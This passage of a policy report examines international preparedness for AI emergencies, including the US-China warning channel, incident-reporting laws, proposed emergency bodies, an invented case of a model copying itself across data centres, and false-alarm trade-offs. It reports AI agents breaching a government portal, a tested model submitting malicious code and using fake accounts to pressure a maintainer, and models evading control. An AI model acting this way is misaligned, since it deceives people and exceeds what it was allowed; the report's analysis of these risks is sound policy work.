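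In a speech on 10 November, Bessent confirmed that each government would be able to warn the other directly about a serious incident, and said he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also said that relations between the two countries are defined by the relationship between Trump and Xi (Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026). If so, the warning channel may not last once either leader loses interest in it.

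Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision that uses AI. The Reuters report of his remarks does not mention the alert channel (Reuters, via AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). More than a week later, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

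BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had also reached a wider agreement to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The report is weak evidence of such an agreement, because Bessent listed the military understanding among the trip's main achievements and would presumably have mentioned a wider safety agreement too. The Shenzhen meeting seems to have produced a principle about weapons but no procedure for emergencies.

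Most of the six questions about emergency authority therefore have no public answer here. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. There is no deadline for warnings, though Bessent expected them to be swift. Nothing suggests that a government would be legally required to give one.

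Bessent also described the channel as a way for each government to report incidents involving its own models. That leaves out a model built in a third country, and perhaps a freely downloadable one that criminals are running elsewhere. Other governments are not part of the arrangement, so if an American model copied itself onto servers in China, Brazil, India and Germany, the channel would carry a warning only to China.

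### A comparison with the 1963 hotline

Berkowitz noted that some people have likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. The original link was a teleprinter. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a message from one leader to the other could take half a day to arrive and be decoded. In June 1963 the two governments signed a short memorandum to set up a direct line. An annex specified the equipment at each end, a cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a backup radio link through Tangier. Each government had to keep its end working continuously and deliver messages promptly to its leader. The line opened ten weeks later.

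The memorandum did not list events that the two sides had to report. They first accepted such a duty in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. The hotline had already proved useful. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that the aircraft he was sending were only going to help the ship.

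The US–China channel could do something similar. Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese hospital network during a test, much as OpenAI's agent broke into an Australian government portal. Beijing could easily mistake this for an attack by the US government. Christopher LaRoche warns in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as summarised by EconoTimes, that without shared criteria for alerts and responses, one side could misread a technical event as an attack. A quick message naming the company and the accounts its agent was using might prevent that, even if the two governments cooperated on nothing else.

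The history of the hotline suggests that lacking a threshold for when to call is a smaller problem than lacking staff and equipment. But a threshold matters more for AI than it did for nuclear weapons. Johnson knew he had aircraft in the air near a war, while the first person to notice an escaped model will probably be an engineer at a company, who needs to know whom to call and when.

A hotline also depends on the other side answering. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon off its coast, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary, even though the two ministries had set up a dedicated telephone link in 2008. Trust has not obviously improved since then. The US government tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent spoke afterwards of "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks,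 according to AsiaOne. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, EconoTimes reported.

### Who has to tell the government

Most advanced AI models belong to private companies, so a government would usually need a company to report an emergency before it could warn others. Four sets of rules have the most influence on how soon authorities in Europe, the United States and China would hear of one.

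| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | The European Commission's AI Office | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since January 2026 |
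| New York's RAISE Act | A new office in the state's financial regulator | 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| China's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents | Internet regulators, and for critical infrastructure its supervisors and the police | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other operators | Since November 2025 |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The voluntary code of practice sets deadlines in days. It counts the theft of a model's weights, or a model's own escape with them, as a serious cybersecurity breach, and gives developers that have signed it five days to report either. The AI Office, which serves 27 countries, is the closest there is to an international recipient of such reports, but it has no duty to alert governments outside the EU.

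California's law has a much higher threshold for the same event. A loss of control or a theft of weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or injury. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. Developers might therefore not have to report a model that escaped through an ordinary software flaw and had not yet hurt anyone. The 24-hour rule would not change this, because it only shortens the deadline for events that already qualify.

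New York's deadline is much shorter than California's usual one, but it starts only when a developer determines that an incident has occurred. The New York law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and allows a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

AI companies appear to have no general duty under federal law to report such incidents to the federal government. California's emergency office is allowed to pass reports on but does not have to. Bessent could therefore be responsible for warning China about an event that no one was legally required to report to him. In practice, the leading companies often talk to federal officials and would probably tell them about anything serious, but this depends on the companies' goodwill.

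China's deadlines are far shorter, and the reports go to the state bodies that would advise its leaders. But the rules deal with cybersecurity in general, so they would cover an AI agent that disabled a power company's network but probably not a model that escaped without disrupting anything.

China has also begun to plan for AI emergencies. Its national emergency plan, revised in February 2025, includes AI among the risks that officials should monitor, and that April Xi called for early-warning and emergency-response systems for AI. In July 2026 the chair of a high-level meeting in Shanghai issued a statement calling for "necessary international crisis-management mechanisms", though it does not commit anyone to build them. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement there to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, which might one day host such a mechanism.

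Every deadline for AI developers in the table starts when the company learns of the incident, so none of them shortens the delay between an incident and its discovery. In the Australian case, even a one-hour deadline would have produced a report about two months after the breach.

### How ready governments are

In November 2026, the Beijing-based World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* assessed how well 24 countries had prepared for the risks of advanced AI. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge helped lead the programme that produced the study, and companies including Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei contributed.

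The researchers chose 22 indicators and looked for public evidence on each, such as a law, an official reporting channel or the record of an exercise. For each indicator, they placed each country in one of five tiers and called its arrangements "relatively stable" if it was in the top two. They did not add up the results or rank the countries. Four indicators directly concern emergencies.

| Indicator | Needed for the second-highest tier | Countries in the top two tiers |
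|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of AI risks | A responsible official body and a risk report, with regular publication or warnings | About two-thirds |
| Emergency response | A plan that covers AI; coordination between agencies, a review or a recovery record; and an exercise or a real response | About 40 per cent |
| Warning and exercises across borders | A multinational exercise with an AI scenario, plus a sharing agreement or joint notices | Under 30 per cent |
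| Incident reporting | An official channel, a legal duty to report, and a public record of handling a specific incident | About a quarter |

About 16 of the 24 countries have an established way of monitoring AI risks, but about six have one for receiving incident reports, and at most seven have one for warning other countries and holding joint exercises with them. This gap is plausible because a ministry can publish a risk report on its own, whereas a reporting duty needs a law and companies that comply with it, and a joint exercise needs a willing partner.

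The figures probably overstate how prepared the world is, because 13 of the 24 countries are rich and only three (Egypt, Ethiopia and India) are in the lower-income groups. The criteria also do not measure speed. A country could reach the second tier for emergency response with a written plan, a rule on coordination between agencies and one exercise, even if its officials would need a week to find the right engineer.

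In other ways, the method may understate what governments can do. The researchers counted a rule only if it specifically addressed AI, which would probably exclude China's one-hour deadline for cyber incidents. They relied on public documents, but governments have good reasons to keep some emergency plans secret. The researchers acknowledge that failing to find an arrangement does not prove that a country lacks one. The study also leaves out military AI.

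The researchers did not count the US–China channel because it was not in place by their cutoff of 31 August. By their criteria, a sharing agreement that explicitly covers AI is enough for the middle tier on cross-border warning. To reach the next tier, the two countries would have to take part in a multinational exercise, and neither has announced one. The World Internet Conference recommends such exercises, along with specialist contact points in each country, agreed criteria for escalation and deadlines for responding. Its model is the exercise WHO organised in April 2026 to test how information and staff would move between countries in an epidemic.

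### A test that went wrong in July 2026

In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its cyber safeguards. During the test, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

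The AI reporting rules probably did not require anyone to report this incident. The EU's definition of a serious incident depends mainly on serious harm, and nobody had stolen the model or broken into Anthropic's systems. California's law applies only if someone is injured or the model deceives its developer, and this model was deceiving an outsider. New York's law was not yet in force. All these rules also place the duty to report on the model's developer, but a government body was running the test and was best placed to know what had happened.

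The US–China channel did not exist in July, and it would have been poorly suited to this case. The model was American, the tester was British, and the project's users could have been in any country. If the maintainer had accepted the malicious code and other companies had installed it, the governments of those companies' countries would have needed a warning.

Other states could learn of the July incident because the institute and Anthropic each chose to publish a detailed analysis in October. Other governments probably learned more from these analyses than they would have from a short mandatory notice, but by then they could use the information only to prepare for the next case. The incident was a near miss, and current rules are weakest on near misses. Even in the study of 24 countries, a country could reach the second tier for incident reporting without covering them.

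### The cryptographic weaknesses

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency, which both breaks and protects codes, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies had found weaknesses, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public, and told the US government about them. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, announced no pause. In it, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

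No AI system had escaped and nobody had been hurt, so the AI reporting rules do not seem to have required the companies to tell anyone, but they told the US government anyway. It is unclear whether they or the US government also warned allied governments, and others may have first heard about it from the newspaper. Yet banks, hospitals and ministries in every country rely on cryptography, often on the same published methods, so a serious weakness could affect all of them at once.

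The United States and China seem unlikely to use the US–China channel to share news of a newly discovered weakness. Such a discovery may not count as an "incident", and a government that learns of a weakness before its rivals may prefer to use it for spying. The United States has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose the software flaws its agencies find or keep them secret. Since 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws to the government within two days, and it generally forbids people to share unpublished flaws with foreigners other than the product's maker. Both governments have thus arranged to learn of weaknesses early, but neither has promised to tell the other.

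A detailed public warning could help attackers, so there is a real case for secrecy. But the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who favours careful disclosure, argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that no one can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If she is right, secrecy will delay attackers only for a limited time, and only the governments that know about the weakness can use that time to replace their systems.

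## Proposals for an AI emergency body, tested on one scenario

The channel between Washington and Beijing can carry a warning, but nobody is responsible for organising a joint response. Scholars, research institutes and some heads of government have proposed ways to change this. Some proposals would give an international body little more than a telephone and a contact list, while others would let it halt work at AI companies in every member country.

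### Warning and convening

Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency in 2021. He modelled it on the IAEA and gave it several tasks, including early notification of emergencies. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez has suggested a lighter tool, based on Interpol's red notices for wanted people. An AI notice could contain a description of a dangerous system and a request for every country to look for it. Governments would not have to agree first on what to do if they found it.

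An escaped model has no obvious equivalent of the photograph or passport number that police use to recognise a wanted person. Its developer could circulate a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's files that does not reveal their contents. But even a tiny change to a file produces a different code, and cloud companies generally do not look inside their customers' files. A notice would probably also have to describe behaviour, such as unusual network traffic, and some innocent customers would match the description.

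*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) has the most political support of the proposals. Norway's prime minister and Finland's president launched the joint statement on 21 September, and by the next day leaders or ministers of 21 countries and the president of the European Commission had signed it. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The statement calls for mandatory testing of models before release and shared reporting of serious safety incidents. It also asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

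The institution could therefore call a meeting, but the statement does not mention a power to declare an emergency or order anything. Its trigger, a capability threshold, is also poorly suited to emergencies because it concerns what a model can do, such as help someone make a biological weapon. States would meet when a well-guarded model crossed the threshold, but not necessarily when a weaker one escaped. One of the signatories, Anthony Albanese, had known for up to eleven days about the OpenAI agent in his government's statistics portal. That event mattered because of where the agent had gone, and it might never have triggered a capability threshold.

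Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints, according to Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026), in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*. Carney chaired the Financial Stability Board from 2011 to 2018, so he may have that model in mind. If so, the new body would coordinate and make recommendations, and its members would keep the power to act.

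### Plans prepared in advance

In *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, an article for TIME magazine, Jon Truby of the Centre for International Law in Singapore proposes that governments agree on a plan within the UN, using legal tools they already have, instead of creating a new agency. He would first define an AI emergency as an extraordinary event that risks severe harm across borders and exceeds any one country's capacity to cope. The definition would include events in which governments only suspect that AI is involved. This is sensible because the first signs of an AI emergency may look like an ordinary power cut or network failure, and investigators may need weeks to find the cause.

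The plan would also include triggers, a severity scale and a global coordinator who could quickly convene governments and experts. Officials would have authenticated ways to reach each other and the public without the internet, such as radio. The plan would list containment measures in advance, including slowing down high-risk AI services and switching critical infrastructure to manual control. In a later article, *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, Truby adds shutdown measures and a single authorised channel for communicating with an AI system that has escaped human control. He worries that governments and companies might otherwise negotiate with it separately.

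In 2024, governments rejected a similar proposal to give the UN Secretary-General standing authority to convene an Emergency Platform. Truby's coordinator would probably meet the same objections. But countries could carry out some of his plan without the UN. Each could name a 24-hour contact point, check whether its emergency laws cover AI infrastructure and rehearse its response to an AI model failure. A severity scale could build on existing work. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* describes official Chinese guidelines from September 2025 that sort security incidents at generative AI services into ten categories and four levels of severity.

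IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), which came out of a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western researchers, urged states to prepare for AI emergencies. Its signatories included Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, two of China's most prominent figures in AI.

The most detailed plan comes from Chatham House. Wilkinson and colleagues compared the responses to the financial crisis of 2008, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and COVID-19. They concluded that the response in 2008 succeeded because it met four conditions at once:

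1. Symmetric harm: the crisis hurt the major powers about equally, so none could treat it as a rival's problem.
2. Existing institutions: governments could use bodies and procedures that they already had.
3. Epistemic clarity: people broadly agreed on what had gone wrong.
4. Concentrated authority: a few actors with recognised expertise had the power to decide.

COVID-19 was a far larger disaster but did not meet these conditions. Governments blamed each other for the virus, many people distrusted the experts, and WHO was too weak to take charge. Three cases are not enough to establish a rule, and the harm in 2008 was not symmetric, since Iceland suffered unusually badly. The conditions are also meant to explain whether a crisis leads to lasting reforms, not whether anyone contains it in the first hours. They are still useful for deciding what to prepare, because governments can work on all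 of them beforehand except the condition that a disaster hurt the United States and China equally.

Chatham House's first recommendation is to draft agreements now and keep them ready. Its example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which cut the use of hydrofluorocarbons, a group of greenhouse gases. A US-led draft had been ready for years before enough governments would accept it. States would settle an AI agreement's scope and main duties in advance but write it in separate parts, so that they could choose the parts that fitted the crisis. A natural first part would be a narrow agreement of the kind Dario Amodei proposed to the Security Council, according to Xinhua, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

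The second recommendation is to give AI safety and security institutes formal duties in a crisis. These institutes already have experts and agreements with developers that most ministries lack. They include the British one whose test went wrong in July 2026. Wilkinson and colleagues also recommend that governments create domestic emergency powers that take effect automatically when certain conditions are met. Officials could then demand data quickly, temporarily restrict how a company operates and contact their foreign counterparts. Teams of experts from several institutes would help diagnose the problem and limit the damage.

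The institutes are probably the best available home for such teams, but the July test showed that an institute experimenting with dangerous models may cause the incident it then has to judge, so somebody else should also be able to raise the alarm. Chatham House also suggests starting with countries that already trust each other, such as the G7 or the English-speaking intelligence allies. This would make the teams quicker to set up, but it would exclude China and most of the countries that rent computing power to foreigners.

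### Powers to halt AI work

Stronger proposals would let states intervene together in AI companies' work. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) came from the same Beijing-based programme that later assessed 24 countries' preparations. The paper argues that current arrangements lack a rapid international mechanism to halt dangerous research or deployments, and it recommends joint measures that states could start quickly when they identify a potential catastrophe. States could suspend hazardous research, restrict the flow of money and technology, or stop the use of a dangerous system. A platform with a mandate from the UN General Assembly would coordinate governance more broadly, and conventions would gradually make some duties binding.

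The report does not specify who would decide to suspend research, by what vote or on what evidence. The precedent it cites for joint intervention is WHO's Emergency Committee, which only gives advice. States that wanted a power to suspend research would have to model it on the oil agreement or the Security Council.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that believes superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, has drafted a treaty with much firmer duties. Its *Summary* (2026) describes fifteen articles, the first of which forbids signatories to develop superintelligence or let anyone in their territory work towards it. In the full draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI argues that the rules must be strict because a superintelligence must not escape even once. On this view, an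 emergency response would come too late to help, so nearly all the effort should go into prevention.

A related draft does include something close to an emergency order. Under *Article IV*, a new agency could order a pause in a training run, the long computation that produces a model, if monitoring revealed worrying capabilities or behaviour. The order could cover a whole class of training runs and would last until the agency considered it safe to continue. A government that discovered an unauthorised run above the treaty's size limits would have to halt it and report it. This is the clearest binding power in any of the proposals. It would not directly address a finished model that had already escaped, but an agency that monitored large data centres would have a better chance of finding the copies.

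*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, an earlier draft, combines a ban on training very large models with a duty to develop and test emergency plans. *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* goes further than any of these. It proposes concentrating most of the world's computing power for frontier AI in a few secure facilities run by an international organisation. That organisation could stop dangerous activity by cutting off access to its own machines, without needing a government to pass on its orders. But the United States would have to give up most of its lead in AI, and there is no sign that it would consider this.

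### Who could stop a running model

All the other proposals rely on somebody else to carry out a shutdown. An AI model needs chips, a building to house them, electricity and usually a network connection. Different companies often control these, and each can do something the others cannot.

| Who | What they could do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Withdraw the model from its own service, cancel its passwords and permissions, explain how it behaves | Has no control over copies on other people's machines |
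| Cloud provider or data-centre owner | Suspend accounts, isolate or switch off servers, preserve records | Has to find the right machines, which other customers may share |
| Chip owner or manufacturer | Stop renting or supplying chips | Can rarely switch off a chip that somebody else holds |
| Network operator | Block certain traffic or disconnect a whole site | The copy may keep running inside the site |
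| Electricity company | Cut the power | Sites have generators, and neighbours lose power too |

For most escaped models, the cloud provider would probably matter most, because it can stop the copy with the least damage to anyone else and its records may show where other copies went. The developer is indispensable because its engineers know what the model can do and how to recognise it. Wilkinson and colleagues want investment in chips that report their location and use, but such chips do not yet exist on a large scale.

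Gruetzemacher recommends escalating steps against a hostile AI system, grouped into three classes by severity. The mildest class includes isolating particular machines and using other AI systems against the hostile one. The second is the first to include a coordinated international response, along with cutting off networks and computing power. In the most extreme class, responders accept catastrophic damage to the public to prevent something even worse.

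Governments may also lack the legal power to order such measures. A London think tank's study, reported by TIME, found that the British government lacked the emergency powers needed for an AI disaster. The study recommended powers to make technology companies share information and to restrict public access to their models. If a country with one of the world's leading AI institutes lacks these powers, many others presumably do too.

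### Why nobody can recall released weights

A developer that offers a model only through its own website or service can withdraw the model by closing that service. If the developer publishes the weights, everyone who downloads them has a complete working copy, which they can run offline, without the developer's permission, and with the safeguards removed. Taking the files off a public site stops new downloads from that site but does not affect existing copies.

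Copying is also quick. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up about one terabyte and fits on a drive the size of a phone. A connection of ten gigabits per second can transfer it in about 13 minutes. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and about a week later somebody posted them on an internet forum. Meta asked websites to remove the copies, but the model stayed in circulation.

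No company could carry out an emergency order to "withdraw" a dangerous model whose weights were public, but an international body could still help make large-scale misuse harder. Running a model of that size at a useful speed takes roughly eight of the most powerful AI chips, which most people do not have. Governments could ask cloud companies to refuse to host the model and could fix the weaknesses it was good at exploiting, though these steps would not fully reverse the effects of the release.

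### An invented case in three countries

The following case is invented. At two o'clock on a Saturday morning, an engineer at an Irish data centre notices that a customer's servers are running a very large AI model. Three hours later, she finds that somebody opened the account with stolen company details. By hour 6, her employer has reached an American developer, which recognises the model as one of its own unreleased models. The developer finds that copies have also been running for nine days in Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, in data centres owned by two other companies.

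Nobody knows whether a thief put them there or the model copied itself. The model has not harmed anyone so far. But when the Irish company suspends one account, a new one opens in Malaysia 40 minutes later. The engineers conclude that they must suspend every copy at the same moment, since any surviving copy could restart the others. Each country could easily deal with the servers on its own territory, but it is hard to get all the countries to act together.

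Suppose states had copied each of the five existing procedures for AI, with the same deadlines, voting rules and membership, and the Irish government heard from the data centre at hour 6. The latest times in the table follow from the written rules. The other times are guesses based on the fastest each system has worked.

| Procedure | First warning abroad | Joint decision | Force of the decision |
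|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Hour 78 at the latest | The same day if the affected states agree, several days if not | Recommendation |
| Nuclear | About hour 8 | None | Each government decides for itself |
| Central banks | About hour 8, to members only | Perhaps hour 24 | Separate national orders, timed together |
| Oil | About hour 12 | Hour 204 at the latest | Binding on members |
| Security Council | About hour 12 | Day 2 at best, possibly weeks | Binding on all states |

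Under the health procedure, this would be a reportable event even though nobody has been hurt, because it is unusual and has already crossed borders. The Irish authorities could take three days to assess and report it. The engineer could also tip off the international office, and Ireland would then have a day to respond. Once the head of the office declared an emergency, the office might recommend that all three countries suspend the servers at six o'clock that evening. The procedure would stall if one country refused, perhaps because a hospital used the same machines. A model with internet access could also read news of a public declaration, so the office would do better to send its recommendation privately and make the announcement afterwards.

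Under the nuclear procedure, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates would probably hear of the incident sooner than under any other system that included them. Ireland would know enough by hour 6 to send the first message, but it might lose time if it expected the United States, as the developer's home government, to do so. Malaysia could ask for foreign experts, and rules on who pays for any damage they cause would already be in place. But the procedure does not assign anyone to set a common shutdown time. If Malaysia suspended its servers at hour 14 while the Emirati authorities were still checking the report, the copies in the Emirates could open new accounts elsewhere.

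The central banks coordinated best on timing in 2008, when six of them announced rate cuts together. A similar group of AI officials could agree by telephone on the minute at which to cut off the copies, and each would give the order at home. This would probably be the quickest solution if every country involved belonged to the group. But neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates had a swap line with the Federal Reserve in 2008, and an AI group might leave them out too. Members would then have to find the right official, on a Saturday, in a country they had never worked with. They would also be held up wherever a member lacked the legal power to give the order.

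The oil procedure has the best rule for reaching a decision, because the measures go ahead unless enough members vote to stop them. But the decision can take eight days, and carrying it out can take another 15. Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates are not in the OECD, so they could not join. A faster version could follow the plan that the oil agency's members approved before the 1991 Gulf War. Members could agree beforehand to suspend the relevant servers for 72 hours if a listed model turned up outside its authorised sites in two or more countries. The director would then only have to confirm the facts and choose the time, which might be possible by hour 12.

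Only the Security Council could bind all three countries without their joining a new agreement. It would first have to determine that an event that had hurt no one was a threat to the peace. China and Russia would want to know how an American company had lost control of its model, and the United States might not want to discuss that in public. Even with goodwill, diplomats would need time to agree on a text. The Council would be more useful later, if one country refused to suspend its servers and the other governments had evidence of the danger.

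If one cloud company owned all three data centres, it could suspend the copies simultaneously without involving any government. A few large companies own much of the world's cloud capacity, so agreements between companies might save more time than agreements between states. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that AI companies work with companies in other sectors on synchronised responses, including shutting down models and delivering software fixes, and agree in advance on what would trigger them.

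Judging by Chatham House's four conditions, this episode would be unlikely to lead to lasting reforms. It did no visible harm, so the major powers had no shared harm to unite them, and nobody could establish whether the cause was theft or escape. The episode could have been a disaster with a slightly different model, but governments might learn very little from it.

### Whether any international response would be too slow

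Some supporters of preparation doubt that international bodies could act in time. Wilkinson and colleagues expect forums that work by consensus to be too slow for an emergency, and prefer private channels between officials who already know each other. The scenario seems to support them, since a model can move to another country in less than 15 minutes, while the slowest of the five procedures can take more than a week to reach a decision. One could conclude that governments should focus on prevention and on automatic devices in their own countries, and leave diplomats to work out afterwards what happened.

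WannaCry is a good example in support of this view. The malicious software began locking computers around the world on Friday 12 May 2017 and disrupted British hospitals. That afternoon Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered a web address he had found in its code, which stopped most of the spread. No international body was involved in this. The United States and Britain jointly blamed North Korea seven months later.

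But the objection applies most strongly to bodies that start deliberating when the emergency begins. States can make the difficult decision earlier, as the oil agency's members did in January 1991, and leave one official to confirm that the expected event has happened. Automatic devices also need some international agreement to work across borders. Gruetzemacher's most severe class of circuit-breakers includes shutdowns in several countries at once in response to accidental failures, such as runaway interactions between AI agents. A government is unlikely to let a foreign signal disconnect its networks unless it has agreed to the conditions first.

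Containing a system is also only the first step. Gruetzemacher warns that an adversarial AI may leave inactive copies on other devices and start again when people relax the restrictions. In the scenario, somebody would have to search many more data centres after the first shutdown and decide when it was safe to reconnect them. This could take weeks and would involve countries that had seen no sign of trouble. An international body that needed two days to assemble a team would miss the first shutdown but could still do most of this later work.

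If governments cannot coordinate a response, some may act alone. Gruetzemacher points out that dealing with a system entrenched worldwide requires either coordination or violating other countries' sovereignty. The United States might be able to hack into the Malaysian servers and disable them within an hour, but Malaysia could reasonably regard this as an attack. Gruetzemacher also cites an analysis from RAND, an American research institute, of two more drastic options, shutting down the internet and exploding a nuclear weapon high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics below. Other countries would have a strong interest in being consulted before anyone tried either of these, even if consulting them delayed the response by a few hours.

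The case for an international response is therefore weakest in the first minutes and much stronger after that. Deciding in advance how to respond can recover some of the lost time, but it leaves officials little opportunity to reconsider. If a developer mistook an innocent customer's model for its own, a 72-hour suspension could shut down that customer's servers in three countries before anyone had checked the match.

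## False alarms, abuse of power and the safeguards against them

An AI emergency body would probably make mistakes like this one even if its officials did their jobs well, because they would have to act on early signs of disaster, most of which turn out to be false. How many false alarms they should accept depends on how much harm a false alarm does and how much harm acting on a real emergency would prevent.

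### When declaring an emergency pays

Let p be the probability that an emergency is real. Declaring an emergency prevents an amount of harm B if it is real and causes an amount of harm C if it is not. On average, declaring one prevents more harm than it causes when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/(B + C).

Suppose joint action against an escaped model would prevent $50 billion of damage, while the same action against a harmless model would waste $1 billion. Acting is then worthwhile if the probability of a real emergency is above 1/51, or about 2 per cent. If officials declared an emergency whenever the probability was just above that, about 50 out of 51 declarations would be false. They would still break even, because the one real emergency would save the $50 billion that the false ones wasted. Some cases would be much clearer, so the overall share of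 false alarms would be lower. But most of a well-run body's declarations could still be false, which would give its critics many failures to cite.

The formula is also easy to abuse. Nobody can reliably tell a 2 per cent chance from a 0.2 per cent chance of something that has hardly ever happened. B is even harder to agree on. Someone who thinks an escaped model might kill everyone can set B so high that any rumour justifies a shutdown.

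The calculation so far assumes that a false alarm doesn't affect the response to later alarms, but people may start to ignore them. If each false alarm made governments 10 percentage points less likely to act on the next real emergency, with $50 billion at stake, the expected cost of a false alarm would rise by $5 billion and the threshold would rise from 2 to about 11 per cent. Missing a real emergency also reduces trust, as WHO found after Ebola in 2014, and this lowers the threshold slightly.

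Lost trust matters most when a response works only if everyone takes part. If half of all governments ignore a warning about an epidemic, the other half can still partly protect their own people. But if any surviving copy of a model can restart the others, suspending half the copies may achieve very little. If suspending half costs $0.5 billion and saves only $5 billion when the alarm is real, acting is worthwhile only if the probability of a real alarm is above about 9 per cent, even without counting the effect on later alarms.

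A false alarm may also make officials more reluctant to raise the next alarm. In *Global Emergency Power in the Age of Ebola*, Heath (2016) thinks that accusations of overreacting to H1N1 probably made WHO officials hesitate over Ebola five years later. The evidence is thin, coming mainly from diplomats' speculation, and budget cuts had also weakened WHO in the meantime.

### Graded alerts

Officials can often check before they act. Suppose checking takes six hours and would settle whether the emergency is real, but a real emergency would do another $5 billion of damage in that time. Acting at once is then better than checking first only if the probability of a real emergency is above about 17 per cent. Below that, the body should check first, even when acting would be better than doing nothing, as it would be at 3 per cent.

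Graded alerts build this into the procedure, with light measures for weak evidence and more burdensome ones for strong evidence. The figures in this table are invented, and each row shows only what a measure adds to the one above it.

| Measure | Added cost if the alarm is false | Added saving if it is real | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privately ask cloud companies to search for the model and keep records | $0.05 billion | $10 billion | 0.5 per cent |
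| Suspend the suspected accounts for 72 hours | $0.95 billion | $40 billion | 2.3 per cent |
| Disconnect whole data centres | $9 billion | $5 billion | 64 per cent |

A private search is worth making even if the chance of a real emergency is only one in 200, while disconnecting whole data centres makes sense only if an emergency is more likely than not. A body that could only declare a full emergency or stay silent would have to treat both cases the same way.

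Heath proposes a similar approach for health emergencies. WHO would convene an emergency committee long before anyone knew whether there was an emergency. With help from international networks of experts, the committee would follow how well national health systems were coping, and WHO would declare an emergency only if the disease overwhelmed those systems. This would keep declarations rare. The approach would work less well for AI, because every country might cope easily on its own territory while copies of a model kept moving between countries.

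An alert scale with several levels does not guarantee a sensible response. WHO had a six-level scale for influenza in 2009. Its planners had designed it for a deadly bird flu, according to Heath, and when the new virus turned out to be mild, WHO kept the plan but removed references to severity from its materials. An AI body should be free to change the measures attached to a level.

### Experts making political decisions

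Specialists can estimate the probability that an emergency is real, but how much weight to give different people's losses is a political decision. Heath sees this as the main weakness of emergency power in international organisations. States give such power to expert bodies partly because assemblies of governments are slow. The experts then have to make choices that their expertise cannot settle, and they tend to present them as technical. The resulting decisions may be hard to defend on either scientific or political grounds.

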